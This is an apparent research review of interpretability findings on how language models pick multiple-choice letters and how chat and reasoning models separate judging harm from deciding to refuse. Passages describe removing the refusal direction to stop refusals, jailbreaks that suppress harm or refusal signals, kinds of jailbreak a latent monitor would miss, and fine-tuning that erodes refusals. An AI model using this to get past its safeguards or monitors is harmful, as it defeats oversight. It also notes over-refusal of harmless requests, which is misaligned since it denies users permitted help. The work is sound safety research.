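To answer a multiple-choice question, a language model must work out which option is right and then output its letter. A model can manage the first step and fail at the second. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested Chinchilla models of several sizes on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions from many subjects. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 32 percent when they compared the probabilities it assigned to each answer's text, but only 26 percent, about the same as guessing, when it had to give a letter. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 65 percent with texts and 68 percent with letters.

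The model also seems to choose the answer and its letter at different tokens. Researchers first studied the choice of letter at the last token of the prompt. Wong and colleagues later found signs of the choice of answer at the options, several tokens earlier, although their patching results make it harder to say how much the model has decided by then.

### How the last token gets its letter

Take this question:

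```
Which of these is a planet?
(A) Sirius
(B) Mars
(C) the Moon
(D) Halley's Comet
Answer: (
```

The model predicts "B" from its state at the opening bracket, which is the final prompt position. Lieberum and colleagues looked for the parts of Chinchilla 70B that directly raise the right letter's logit at that position. They found that 45 of the model's more than 5,000 attention heads and feed-forward networks accounted for 80 percent of the total positive effect. Some of the 45 were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last token to the right letter in the list and copy it to the output.

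The state at "B" cannot contain the information that B is the right letter, because "B" comes before "Mars". In a preliminary analysis, the researchers traced this information to other heads, which they named content gatherers. These heads attend from the last token to the end of the right option's text, and their output directs the correct letter heads to the matching letter.

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, used activation patching only at the last token. They moved the right answer to a different place in the list and patched between the two versions, one layer at a time. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the state after layer 24 determined which letter the model gave, and a single attention head caused most of this effect. With unusual letters such as Q, Z, R and X, the model at first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not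 in the prompt, and switched to the right letters only at layer 29. One explanation they suggest is that layer 24 encodes the answer's place in the list and layer 29 encodes the letter at that place.

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether the model chooses a place first and then finds its letter. Suppose a second prompt has its right answer in fourth place, under the letter X. A patch from that prompt into the Mars question should make the model answer "D", the fourth letter in the Mars question, if it transfers the place, and "X" if it transfers the letter. They trained a method to find directions in the state that carry only the place. On a small set of simple questions, patching these directions in the best layer gave the output predicted for transferring the place 93 percent of the time in Gemma-2, 91 percent in Llama-3.1 and 100 percent in Qwen-2.5.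 On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the figures were 88 percent for Gemma-2 and 84 percent for Llama-3.1.

In Gemma-2, the right option's place in the list was found at that option's letter in the middle layers and then at the last token. The information at the letter is presumably just the option's number in the list, since the model has not yet reached the option's text.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes how a model could use such a number to retrieve content, based on experiments with stories about characters and objects. An earlier token's state holds the number and the content, and a later token's state holds a copy of the number. An attention head matches the two numbers and copies the content to the later token. In the example, "second" at the bracket would match "second" at the letter B. Models may not rely only on the number, because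 *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) proposes two other ways they retrieve paired items, one based on the queried word itself and one that points directly to the target.

### Reading the winner before the letter

Wong and colleagues point out that experiments at the last token can miss a choice the model made earlier. They studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with 28 layers, and Qwen3-8B, with 36. Their questions were 2,365 items from ARC-Easy and 100 colour questions, in which the prompt states an object's colour and then asks for it. In the planet example, these are the positions that matter:

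| Position | What its state can draw on |
| --- | --- |
| Line break after "Mars" | The question and the first two options |
| Line break after "Halley's Comet" (end of the options) | The question and all four options |
| "Answer" and ":" | The same, plus the cue to answer |
| "(" | The whole prompt; the model predicts the letter here |

They first trained a probe on the line break after each option to predict whether the model would choose that option. The probe was weak in early layers, improved through the middle of the network and stayed strong to the end. They trained it only on the science questions, because the right option in the colour questions repeats a word from the question, and a probe could learn to detect the repetition. Without retraining, the probe ranked the right option first on every colour question in layers 12 to 27 of Llama and 20 to 35 of Qwen. This is good evidence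 that the two kinds of question share a signal, though a perfect score on the colour questions can't rule out that the signal partly reflects repetition.

The states at the letters also held information about earlier options. In the colour questions, the states at "C" formed separate groups depending on whether option B was correct, most clearly in the middle layers. A model could therefore track whether the correct answer has already appeared.

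The researchers then trained a probe, with one output for each of the four options, to predict the overall winner from positions after the whole list. At the end of the options, the probe could identify the winner in the middle layers, before the model had processed the word "Answer". At "Answer: (", its accuracy was poor until the later layers, where it improved sharply. By then, accuracy at the end of the options had fallen again, which may mean that attention had moved the information to the later tokens.

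In an ordinary prompt, the second option is always labelled B, so a probe that outputs "B" may have detected either the letter or the option's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the letters and kept the option texts in place. The planet question might then list "(C) Sirius", "(A) Mars", "(D) the Moon" and "(B) Halley's Comet". Mars is still second, but the model should now answer "A".

They tested the same probes on the shuffled prompts without retraining them. At the end of the options, the probes still identified the winner's place in the list in the middle layers, but they failed to identify its new letter at any layer. At the answer tokens, the probes identified the new letter almost perfectly in the late layers but no longer identified the place. For the shuffled planet question, the probes would therefore indicate "second" after the last option and "A" at the bracket.

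### Patching the correctness signal

To find out whether the model uses the signal at the individual options, Wong and colleagues changed it. They created two kinds of corrupted prompt. If the clean prompt is the original planet question, with the answer B, both of these corrupted versions have the answer C:

- **Moved letter:** the texts stay in order, but Mars gets the letter C and the Moon gets B.
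- **Moved content:** the letters stay in order, but Mars and the Moon trade places.

They then patched the line breaks after the two affected options. Let w be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and let s be a state's correctness score, meaning how far the state extends along w. The patch replaces only this score:

patched state = corrupted state + (s in the clean run − s in the corrupted run) · w

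There are two ways to pair up the line breaks. Matching by letter takes the score after "(B) Mars" in the clean prompt and puts it after "(B) the Moon" in the corrupted one. Matching by content puts it after "(C) Mars". The researchers also tried copying the whole state. These are the recovery scores:

| Copied | Matched by | Llama, moved letter | Llama, moved content | Qwen, moved letter | Qwen, moved content |
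| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness score | Letter | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Correctness score | Content | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Whole state | Letter | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Whole state | Content | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Wong and colleagues take the contrast between the first two rows as a sign that the correctness signal is coupled to the letter. But there is a simpler explanation, which is that matching by content changes almost nothing. Mars is the right answer in both prompts, so its correctness score should be high in both runs, and replacing one high score with another leaves the state nearly as it was. Any signal of correctness would give a recovery score near 0 in this test, whether or not it had anything to do with letters. (The −0.28 suggests that in Llama the score also depends somewhat on where in the list an option stands.)

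Matching by letter gives Mars's high score to the Moon and the Moon's low score to Mars, and the model's output then shifts towards "B", the Moon's letter in the corrupted prompt. The correctness signal at the options therefore causally affects the output, strongly in Llama and more weakly in Qwen, where this one direction restores less than half of the effect.

The whole-state patches suggest that these line breaks also carry information about the letters. In Llama's moved-letter prompts, copying the full states by content moved the state at the line break after "(B) Mars" to the one after "(C) Mars", which fully restored the answer "B". The option's text and its place in the list were the same in both prompts, so the patch must have carried something about the letter. The model may therefore attach a letter to each option as it reads the list, and select which of the four letters to output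 only at the end. Wong and colleagues note, however, that their results do not require the line breaks to represent the output letter explicitly.

In Llama's moved-content prompts, whole-state patches matched by letter restored only 0.18 of the effect, compared with 0.75 for patching the correctness score alone. Replacing the full state after "(B) the Moon" with one from "(B) Mars" probably makes it inconsistent with the surrounding tokens, while changing a single direction leaves most of the state intact.

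### Patching the winner

The signal for the overall winner behaved very differently. The researchers copied the part of the state that the four-way probe uses, one position at a time, at the positions after the options. The recovery score was close to 0 at the end of the options and at "Answer", began to rise at the colon, and jumped above 1 at the bracket. A score above 1 means that the patched runs favoured the clean answer even more than the clean runs did.

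The patch's lack of effect on the moved-letter prompts was to be expected. Mars is the second option in both versions, so if the state at the end of the options records the position of the chosen option, it holds the same information in both runs and patching it would change nothing. In the moved-content prompts, the position of the chosen option differs between versions, but the patch still had almost no effect.

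The planet question is thus a clear example of information that a probe can decode but that doesn't affect the model's answer. After "Halley's Comet", a probe can identify the second option as the winner. If the model relied on that information, replacing it with "third" should change the answer to "C", but the patching results suggest that the model would still answer "B". The same kind of replacement at the bracket does change the answer.

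One likely reason is that the bracket can attend directly to the line breaks after each option, where the correctness signals are unchanged. Chinchilla's content gatherer heads do something similar. The model might also use parts of the state at the end of the options that the probe doesn't capture.

Wong and colleagues warn against comparing the two patching experiments too closely, because one changes a single direction and the other changes several. A single direction can be too narrow to capture what the model uses, but that can't explain the difference in results here, because the single-direction patch was the one that worked. However, that patch also changed two positions at once, while the test at the end of the options changed only one.

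### Whether this is early commitment

Wong and colleagues conclude that the models commit to an option before they reach the request for an answer. But they sampled no continuations from the end of the options, so their experiments do not establish commitment in the sense of a choice that sampled continuations almost never reverse. Their results better support the weaker claim that the model evaluates each option as it reads it and that these evaluations later influence the answer.

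*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence for early evaluation in a much larger model, Llama-70B. The researchers asked the model to pick an item from a list, such as the only fruit. When the question came before the list, the model appeared to mark the matching item while reading it. To test this, the researchers replaced the states at every item so that only one item carried the mark. They also overwrote the states at the last two tokens with states from a prompt that asked a different question. When they did this in early-to-middle layers, the model consistently chose the marked item, even though it fitted neither question.

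When the question came after the list, planted marks had little influence. The model instead used attention heads at the end of the prompt to compare each item with what the question asked for. In a multiple-choice version of the task, disabling 45 of these heads cut accuracy from 100 to 0.4 percent, while disabling 45 random heads had no effect. The model can also use both methods at once, since these heads remained partly active when the question came first. Wong and colleagues put the question first in all of their prompts, the order that makes early evaluation possible.

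The order of the prompt also affects accuracy. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 models reading-comprehension questions with the passage either before or after the question and options. Average accuracy was 69.3 percent with the passage first and 54.5 percent with the passage last, although the last token can attend to everything either way. With the passage last, the model processes the options without information from the passage. Copying the options' states in the middle-to-late layers from passage-first prompts into passage-last prompts raised accuracy to 60.5 percent. Repeating the options after the passage raised it to 62.8 percent.

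These gains suggest that the last token cannot fully compensate when the model processes the options without the evidence. In another test, Ok and Lee kept the passage first but blocked the options from attending to it, and accuracy fell to 42.5 percent. This is well below the passage-last figure, even though the options cannot attend to the passage in either case, so blocking may also disrupt the model in other ways.

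It is unclear how well the two-stage account applies to other models and prompts. Wong and colleagues tested two fairly small models with one prompt template. Even these two models differ in how they represent the list, since shuffling the letters rearranged the states at the letters much more in Qwen than in Llama. They also note that a model may use a different strategy when the prompt asks for an explanation, written reasoning or the text of the answer instead of a single letter.

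## Judging a request harmful and deciding to refuse it

Refusing a harmful request resembles answering a multiple-choice question, because the model has to evaluate the request and then turn that evaluation into a particular output. When a chat model refuses "How do I kill a process on my laptop?" or complies with a plainly harmful request, it may have misjudged the request, or it may have judged it correctly without the judgement affecting the reply.

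*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that the difference matters for fixing the model. If the representation of harm has degraded, the model needs more or better safety training data. If the representation is intact but no longer determines the reply, the link between them needs repair. Refusal rates can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have looked for the judgement and the decision inside the model. They have found signs of the judgement at the last token of the user's request and of the decision at the template tokens that follow it.

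### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction in the residual stream that largely controls whether a chat model refuses. They computed it by subtracting the average state on harmless requests from the average state on harmful ones, at a chat-template token after the request. Adding this direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model stop refusing harmful ones. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, later found several independent directions that affect refusal, so describing one as "the refusal direction" is a simplification.

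The most accurate way to check for a refusal is to generate the whole reply and read it. Arditi and colleagues also used a cheaper measure at the final prompt position. They added up the probabilities of the tokens that usually open a model's refusals, such as "I", and called the total P. They then computed

refusal metric = log(P / (1 − P))

which is positive when a refusal is more likely than not. They used this metric to filter their data, dropping harmful requests that scored below zero and harmless requests that scored above it. What remained was harmful requests that the model would probably refuse and harmless requests that it would probably accept. Data like this can't show whether a direction represents harm or refusal, because the two always occur together.

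### Four groups of requests

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied harm and refusal separately by examining harmful requests that models accept and harmless requests that they refuse. They had noticed that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request are missing. This could be because the models have rarely seen prompts in that format, or because they form the refusal at the template tokens. The last instruction token and the final prompt position can both draw on the whole request, so the researchers asked what changes between them.

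They sorted plainly worded requests into four groups: harmful requests that the model refused, harmful requests that it accepted, harmless requests that it refused, and harmless requests that it accepted. The refused harmful requests and the accepted harmless ones, where the model behaved as intended, served as reference groups. For any other request, the researchers compared its state x with both groups at the same token position:

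score = similarity of x to the refused harmful group − similarity of x to the accepted harmless group

If the states at a position reflect harmfulness, an accepted harmful request should have a high score there. If they reflect refusal, it should have a low one. The opposite holds for a refused harmless request. The results differed between the two positions:

| Request | Closer group at the last instruction token | Closer group at the final prompt position |
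| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

Hidden states at the last instruction token group by whether the request is harmful, while those at the final prompt position group by whether the model is about to refuse.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also tested the neighbouring positions, including every template token and the three tokens before the template. Averaged over the middle layers, only the last instruction token gave the harmfulness pattern for both mismatched groups in all the models. Such a narrow pattern is surprising, since the token before a final question mark usually has access to nearly the whole request. One possible reason is that punctuation signals the end of a sentence, so the model may collect information there about what came before.

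The position also has a drawback. Unlike a template token, the last instruction token varies between prompts, and may be a question mark, a full stop or an ordinary word. Its state depends partly on which token it is, so a difference in state between two groups of requests could partly reflect how the requests end.

Vocabulary can mislead a probe in a similar way. Maruyama and Pace used harmfulness directions at 39 stages of Olmo 3 7B's training to rank harmful requests above harmless ones. They scored the rankings by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful request ranks above a random harmless one. The scores were around 0.9 or higher even near the start, when the model had learned almost nothing. After a language model reworded the test requests, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, because the early directions had mostly picked up telltale words. The fully trained model still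 scored high.

The mismatched groups partly address this problem. Models often refuse harmless requests because they contain alarming words, as in the question about killing a process. If the states at the last instruction token mainly reflected such words, the states for these requests should have resembled those for harmful requests, but they did not.

### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues next computed a harmfulness direction in the same way as the refusal direction, but at the last instruction token. Steering harmless requests along it made the models refuse them, just as steering along the refusal direction does, so the two directions could be versions of the same thing.

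Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2, which suggests that the model represents the two separately. A similarity of 1 would mean that the directions are identical, and 0 that they are perpendicular. But the directions come from different token positions, and states at different positions can vary along different directions for reasons unrelated to harm or refusal.

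The reply inversion task is a better test because it reverses the usual link between harm and refusal:

1. The researchers place a request in a sentence, such as "User wants to make a cake."
2. They then ask whether the prompt could cause harm, and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
3. Without steering, the model should answer "No" for the cake and "Certainly" for a harmful request.
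4. They steer the model along one of the two directions and check whether the answer changes.

In an ordinary chat, judging a request harmful leads to a refusal, so both directions push the output the same way. In this task, judging the request harmful leads to "Certainly", a word that usually opens an acceptance. The directions should now push the output in opposite ways if one represents harm and the other produces refusals. The typical results were:

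| Request | No steering | Steering along the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless | "No" | "Certainly" | "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | "No" (with the direction reversed) | "No" |

The refusal direction changes the answer for the harmful request from "Certainly" to "No". This shows that the direction has an effect, which the harmless request alone couldn't show because its answer doesn't change. If the direction made requests seem more harmful, the answer for the harmful request should have stayed "Certainly".

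In the discussion below the online version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is not a refusal, because a model that refused would decline to answer at all. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that it may work shallowly, by directly producing words that the model uses to refuse. They said that without the forced choice between "Certainly" and "No", the steered model sometimes ignores the question and declines, and sometimes gives an answer similar to "No". The task therefore shows that the refusal direction doesn't change the judgement of harm, but it doesn't show whether the direction represents a decision to decline or a tendency towards negative words.

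A partial replication gives weaker support. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) steered other models along a harmfulness direction, which flipped 33 percent of judgements in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it flipped 23 percent at first, but none in a stricter test that compared it with random directions of the same size. It even pushed Llama's answers towards "safe". The causal evidence was therefore replicated in Qwen, but it is uncertain how far it extends to newer Llama models.

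### A wrong judgement or a judgement without effect

At the final prompt position, accepted harmful requests resemble accepted harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the position represents refusal. But they also point out that the same grouping would appear if the position represented harmfulness and the model had accepted the harmful requests because it misclassified them as harmless.

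Their answer relies on the reply inversion task. If the direction at the final prompt position represented harmfulness, adding it to the cake request should have changed the answer to "Certainly". This is good evidence about what the direction does, but weaker evidence about why the model accepted any particular harmful request, because information about harm could be present at the last instruction token and then be lost or distorted before reaching the end of the prompt. Patching that information into the later tokens of wrongly accepted requests would test this more directly.

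Zhao and colleagues also applied the two scores to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The refusal score was low for jailbreaks overall, but the harmfulness score stayed high for some kinds. In those cases, the model seems to represent the request as harmful and comply anyway. They similarly found that retraining models to accept harmful requests changed the harmfulness signal little.

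### What happens at the template tokens

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, tested the role of the template in six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length in tokens. They then added up how much attention each head paid from the final prompt position to the request and to the template, and compared the totals:

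attention shift = average attention on harmful requests − average attention on harmless requests

When the request was harmful, attention shifted systematically from the request to the template, as one would expect if the template tokens' states already contained the relevant information. The researchers then used patching to test whether the model relies on this information. They replaced the states in either the request or the template with those from a run on the matching harmless request, and measured how much more likely the model became to comply. Patching the template had a much larger effect than patching the request.

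Some of this advantage is expected because their template region includes the final prompt position, and patching the request comes too late once later tokens have copied the relevant information from it. The result is consistent with models completing their decision in the template, but it doesn't show that they judge the request there.

The template tokens seem to contain some information about harm as well as refusal. Leong and colleagues trained harmfulness probes on them, and some of these probes also detected harmful content in the model's replies. A probe trained on ordinary requests could have learned to detect refusal instead of harm, because chat models refuse most harmful requests. Such a probe should have failed on the harmful replies, because a model isn't refusing when it writes harmful content.

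Researchers differ on which template token to use. Zhao and colleagues read refusal at the last one. *COSMIC* (2025) computes candidate refusal directions at each of the last five and selects the best combination of token and layer. It uses template tokens because their states contain less of the request's specific content and are close to where the model generates its first output token. Reblitz-Richardson uses the token just before the header that opens the assistant's turn, slightly before the end of the prompt.

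Reblitz-Richardson estimated that the states at that token effectively spread over only 14.7 dimensions in OLMo-3-7B, 8.6 in Qwen2.5-7B and 10.2 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with more than 33 for states at content tokens in the same layers. The low numbers are partly expected, because the token is the same in every prompt. They also make it unreliable to compare directions between the two kinds of token, which is another reason not to put much weight on the low cosine similarity in Llama 2.

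If models learn to refuse at the template tokens, later training that includes those tokens could damage refusals more than training without them. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They used knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", to train models on harmless tasks with or without the chat template. They then tested all the models with the template.

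On one safety benchmark, the small Gemma model originally complied with 16.0 percent of harmful requests. This rose to 51.4 percent after training with the template, but only to 19.2 percent after training without it. Training with the template also changed the refusal direction more than training without it did.

The large increase appeared only when both the student and the teacher used the template, although Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the student's use of it. The figure was 18.3 percent when only the student used the template and 16.9 percent when only the teacher did. Mismatched formats may make the student learn less from the teacher overall, including less of whatever weakens its refusals.

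### What the refusal decision draws on

The simplest account of these results is that the model judges harm at the last instruction token and turns this judgement into a refusal at the template tokens. Reblitz-Richardson tested how much of the decision depends on harm by patching parts of the state between matched requests in OLMo-3-7B. In one pair, the first request asked for help embezzling an employer's funds and the second asked for help managing them honestly.

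Across 42 such pairs, patching only the harmfulness direction reproduced 0.33 of the full patch's effect on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson then patched up to 16 directions that represent moral content more broadly. The effect on the model's moral judgements rose from 0.05 with one direction to 0.66 with 16, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about 0.24. OLMo therefore seems to use information about harm when deciding to refuse, but little of its other moral knowledge. But with so few pairs, the confidence interval for the difference between the effects on judgement and refusal included zero.

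These figures also imply that most of what determines refusal in OLMo lies outside the harmfulness direction. Many attention heads contribute at the decision token. The ten most important accounted for 45 percent of the heads' measured contribution there, and it took 67 heads to reach 80 percent.

Llama-3.1-8B gave a different result. Patching the harmfulness direction alone reproduced 0.59 of the effect on refusal, and patching the broader moral directions reproduced 0.85, so its refusals draw on more than a single harm signal. The result for Qwen2.5-7B lay between the two and was inconclusive. In GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before it answers, the written reasoning can also reverse the decision. The last instruction token and the template may play similar roles in all these models, but the information passed from that token to the template differs between model families.

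### Latent Guard and its limits

Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness position to build a monitor called Latent Guard. It classifies a request as harmful or harmless by checking whether the model's state at the last instruction token is closer to the states for known harmful requests or known harmless ones. An operator can stop the reply if the monitor flags the request, even when the model was about to comply. The monitor doesn't need a second language model, since it uses states that the chat model computes anyway.

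Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to classify unsafe text. They report that on harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75 percent of the time and Llama Guard 3 only 17.8 percent. Latent Guard also did particularly well on harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused. Results on harmless requests matter because a monitor could get a perfect score on the harmful ones by flagging everything.

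Latent Guard's results stand out on persuasion and wrongly refused requests, but Zhao and colleagues describe its overall performance only as comparable to Llama Guard 3 or better. In its best-known result, it missed a quarter of the harmful requests.

A monitor at the final prompt position would instead measure the model's tendency to refuse. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a method for preserving refusals when a model samples with a lot of randomness, reads a single refusal score at the last prompt token. That suits its purpose, because the model already tends to refuse and the method only has to maintain that tendency. The score would be less useful for catching harmful requests that the model is about to accept, because the model's states at that position resemble those for harmless requests.

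Reading the last instruction token works only if the model represents the request as harmful by then, and Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that it does not always do so. They computed harmfulness and refusal directions at the same two positions as Zhao and colleagues and found similar structure in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and separated only in the late layers, so a monitor meant to distinguish harmfulness from refusal also has to read the right layer.

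Chua and colleagues then examined both signals in a late layer for three kinds of successful jailbreak. The first kind left the harmfulness signal high and lowered the refusal signal, as in the cases Zhao and colleagues describe. The second lowered both, so that the requests looked much like harmless ones. The third lowered the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal active, and the model still complied. Chua and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks work by suppressing one signal or the other before the reply begins, but the third kind shows that a refusal signal in the prompt doesn't guarantee a refusal.

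Latent Guard would probably miss the two kinds of jailbreak that lower the harmfulness signal. It could also miss harm that emerges only over several turns of a conversation. But Chua and colleagues found that signs of harm reappeared in the model's states over the first 32 tokens of its reply, strongly for two of the three kinds of jailbreak and more weakly for the third, which had lowered both signals.

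Chua and colleagues used this finding to train models so that the harmfulness and refusal signals become active together on harmful requests, both in the prompt and in the reply. The average jailbreak success rate fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The training also included ordinary examples of refusals, which may explain part of the improvement.

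## Refusal in models that reason before answering

An ordinary chat model has to decide whether to refuse by the time it writes its first word. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it replies, so it could decide to refuse at the start of the reasoning, partway through, or at the template tokens that close the reasoning and open the answer.

Researchers have placed the critical point for refusal at three different positions. One experiment resampled the reasoning sentence by sentence and traced some refusals to the first sentence. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) reports a refusal signal that lasts through the reasoning and drops just before the answer. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop at the first generated token. All three groups studied R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, two small models that learned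 to reason by imitating text from the larger DeepSeek-R1. Differences between models therefore can't fully explain the different results.

### Resampling the reasoning sentence by sentence

The resampling experiment used the two distilled models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. For each of 2,446 harmful and borderline requests, the researchers had a model write several separate pieces of reasoning, then sampled several replies from each piece. A language model scored every reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for detailed and convincing compliance. The average standard deviation of the scores shows how much replies varied before and after the researchers fixed the reasoning:

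| Model | Same request, reasoning free to vary | Same request and same reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

In GPT-OSS-20B, almost none of the variation in the score remained once the reasoning was complete. In the distilled models, about half remained. Some of that may come from differences in how useful the harmful replies were, because the score measures detail as well as refusal.

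To find out which sentences settle the outcome, the researchers chose requests where it depended on the reasoning. For one of these, a request for a post arguing that surrogacy should be illegal, five pieces of reasoning from GPT-OSS-20B led to average scores of 1.00, 0.95, 0, 0 and 0, and replies from the same piece hardly varied. The procedure was then:

1. Cut a piece of reasoning after its first sentence.
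2. Let the model write the rest of the reasoning and the reply ten times, and average the scores.
3. Repeat with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

If the average jumps after a sentence and stays there, that sentence settled the outcome. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the opening sentence settled the outcome for some requests. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome shifted more gradually over the reasoning.

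In a further test, the researchers took several opening sentences with similar meanings that R1-Distill-Llama-8B had written for the same request, and sampled 15 replies from each opening alone. For a request about identity fraud, the averages ranged from 0.00 to 0.98. The same openings gave averages from 0.06 to 0.93 in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, in nearly the same order, perhaps because both models were distilled from the same teacher model. But two of the five openings left the outcome quite uncertain, with averages of 0.32 and 0.48 in the Llama model.

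The researchers picked requests where different reasoning led to different outcomes, so something in the reasoning had to settle the outcome, and the experiment could only show where. It can't show how often an opening sentence matters for ordinary requests. Ten samples are also weak evidence that the model has committed to an outcome, because even if all ten continuations agree, the true rate of reversal could be as high as about 25 percent.

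*Beyond a Single Direction* reports that R1-Distill-Llama-8B's written reasoning also reinforces its refusals, so changing the model's internal states alone reverses them less reliably.

### A refusal score that drops before the answer

Yin and colleagues measured refusal with a probe trained on the last layer's state at the final token of the template that closes the reasoning. The probe learned to distinguish harmful requests that the model had refused from harmless requests with ordinary answers, and was more than 95 percent accurate on held-out examples. The researchers then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning, and called its output the refusal score.

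In models that often complied with harmful requests, including both distilled models, the score rose gradually to a plateau during the reasoning, then fell abruptly at the closing template. The plateau was about as high as in better-aligned models of the same family. In models with better safety results, such as Phi and Qwen3's thinking models, the score fell little or not at all, and sometimes rose at the end.

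Yin and colleagues conclude that the poorly aligned models intend to refuse while they reason, and that something suppresses this intention at the end. However, harm and refusal always occurred together in the probe's training data, as they did in the data used to find the refusal direction, so a high score in the middle of the reasoning might only mean that the text is about something harmful. The drop at the end is more informative, because the request is still harmful in the last few tokens and the probe must therefore be responding to something other than the topic there.

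The probe was also trained at a single token position, so its score may mean something different at other positions. In the four models in the resampling experiment, refusal directions computed from the template tokens after the request were generally quite different from those computed from the reasoning.

Separate measurements of harmfulness and refusal support the view that the plateau largely reflects harmfulness. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, took them at several points in the reasoning of six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. For harmfulness, they trained probes on the updates that attention and the feed-forward networks add to the residual stream. For refusal, they used the logit lens to compute

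refusal evidence = log(sum of exp(logit) over refusal words) − log(sum of exp(logit) over compliance words)

before and after each update. They then compared the change on harmful requests with the change on harmless ones and added up the differences over all layers.

Harmfulness stayed decodable throughout the reasoning, though less clearly in the middle. The feed-forward networks' contribution to refusal was weak a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, then jumped to a median of 16.76 at the position that predicts the first word of the answer. With reasoning turned off, the median there was 13.94. But this measure is biased towards the start of the answer, because a word such as "Sorry" is a likely next token there and an unlikely one in the middle of the reasoning. The model could represent a plan to refuse during the reasoning without yet making such words likely.

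The pattern resembles one in ordinary chat models, which represent harmfulness at the last instruction token and refusal at the final prompt position. In this comparison, the closing template would correspond to the final prompt position, and the reasoning would fall between the instruction and the template.

Another result suggests that the plateau reflects more than harmfulness. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often. The longer reasoning therefore seems to contribute to compliance, and the model can still refuse from the state it is in before the reasoning finishes.

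To explain the drop, the researchers passed each attention head's output at the closing template through the probe. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal. Disabling the top 3 percent of these cut the rate of harmful replies to below 10 percent in poorly aligned models. This shows that the heads matter for refusal, but because the researchers scaled down the heads' output at every token, they may have changed the reasoning as well as the final step.

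### The drop at the first generated token

Yang and colleagues compared three distilled models with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families. They located attention heads that contribute to refusal in each ordinary model, and used them to compute one refusal vector v for each layer. The refusal strength at token t is the average over the L layers:

S(t) = (1/L) · sum over layers of h(t) · v

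where h(t) is the state at that token in each layer. Adding the vectors to the distilled models' states made them safer. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of harmful replies fell from 45 to 21 percent in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 59 to 27 percent in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The vectors therefore affect refusal in both kinds of model.

On harmful prompts, refusal strength was fairly similar in the distilled and ordinary models while they processed the request. At the first generated token, it fell sharply in the distilled models and stayed high in the ordinary ones. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the gap between the two widened from the last prompt token to the first generated one by 189 percent of the average size of the scores involved. The figure was 100 percent for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and only 20 percent for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

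The opening words may account for much of this. An ordinary model often starts a refusal with "I'm sorry", while the distilled models nearly always start with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they later refuse. A low score at "Okay" could therefore reflect how these models usually begin reasoning. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which had the largest drop, also dropped noticeably on harmless requests, although R1-Distill-Qwen-7B stayed fairly stable.

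Yang and colleagues therefore also intervened at this position. On StrongReject, another benchmark of harmful requests, R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave harmful replies to 37.38 percent of requests and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to 49.20 percent. Starting the reasoning with the word "Safety" cut these figures to 4.47 and 20.13 percent. Adding the refusal vectors only at the first generated token cut them to 7.35 and 15.02 percent.

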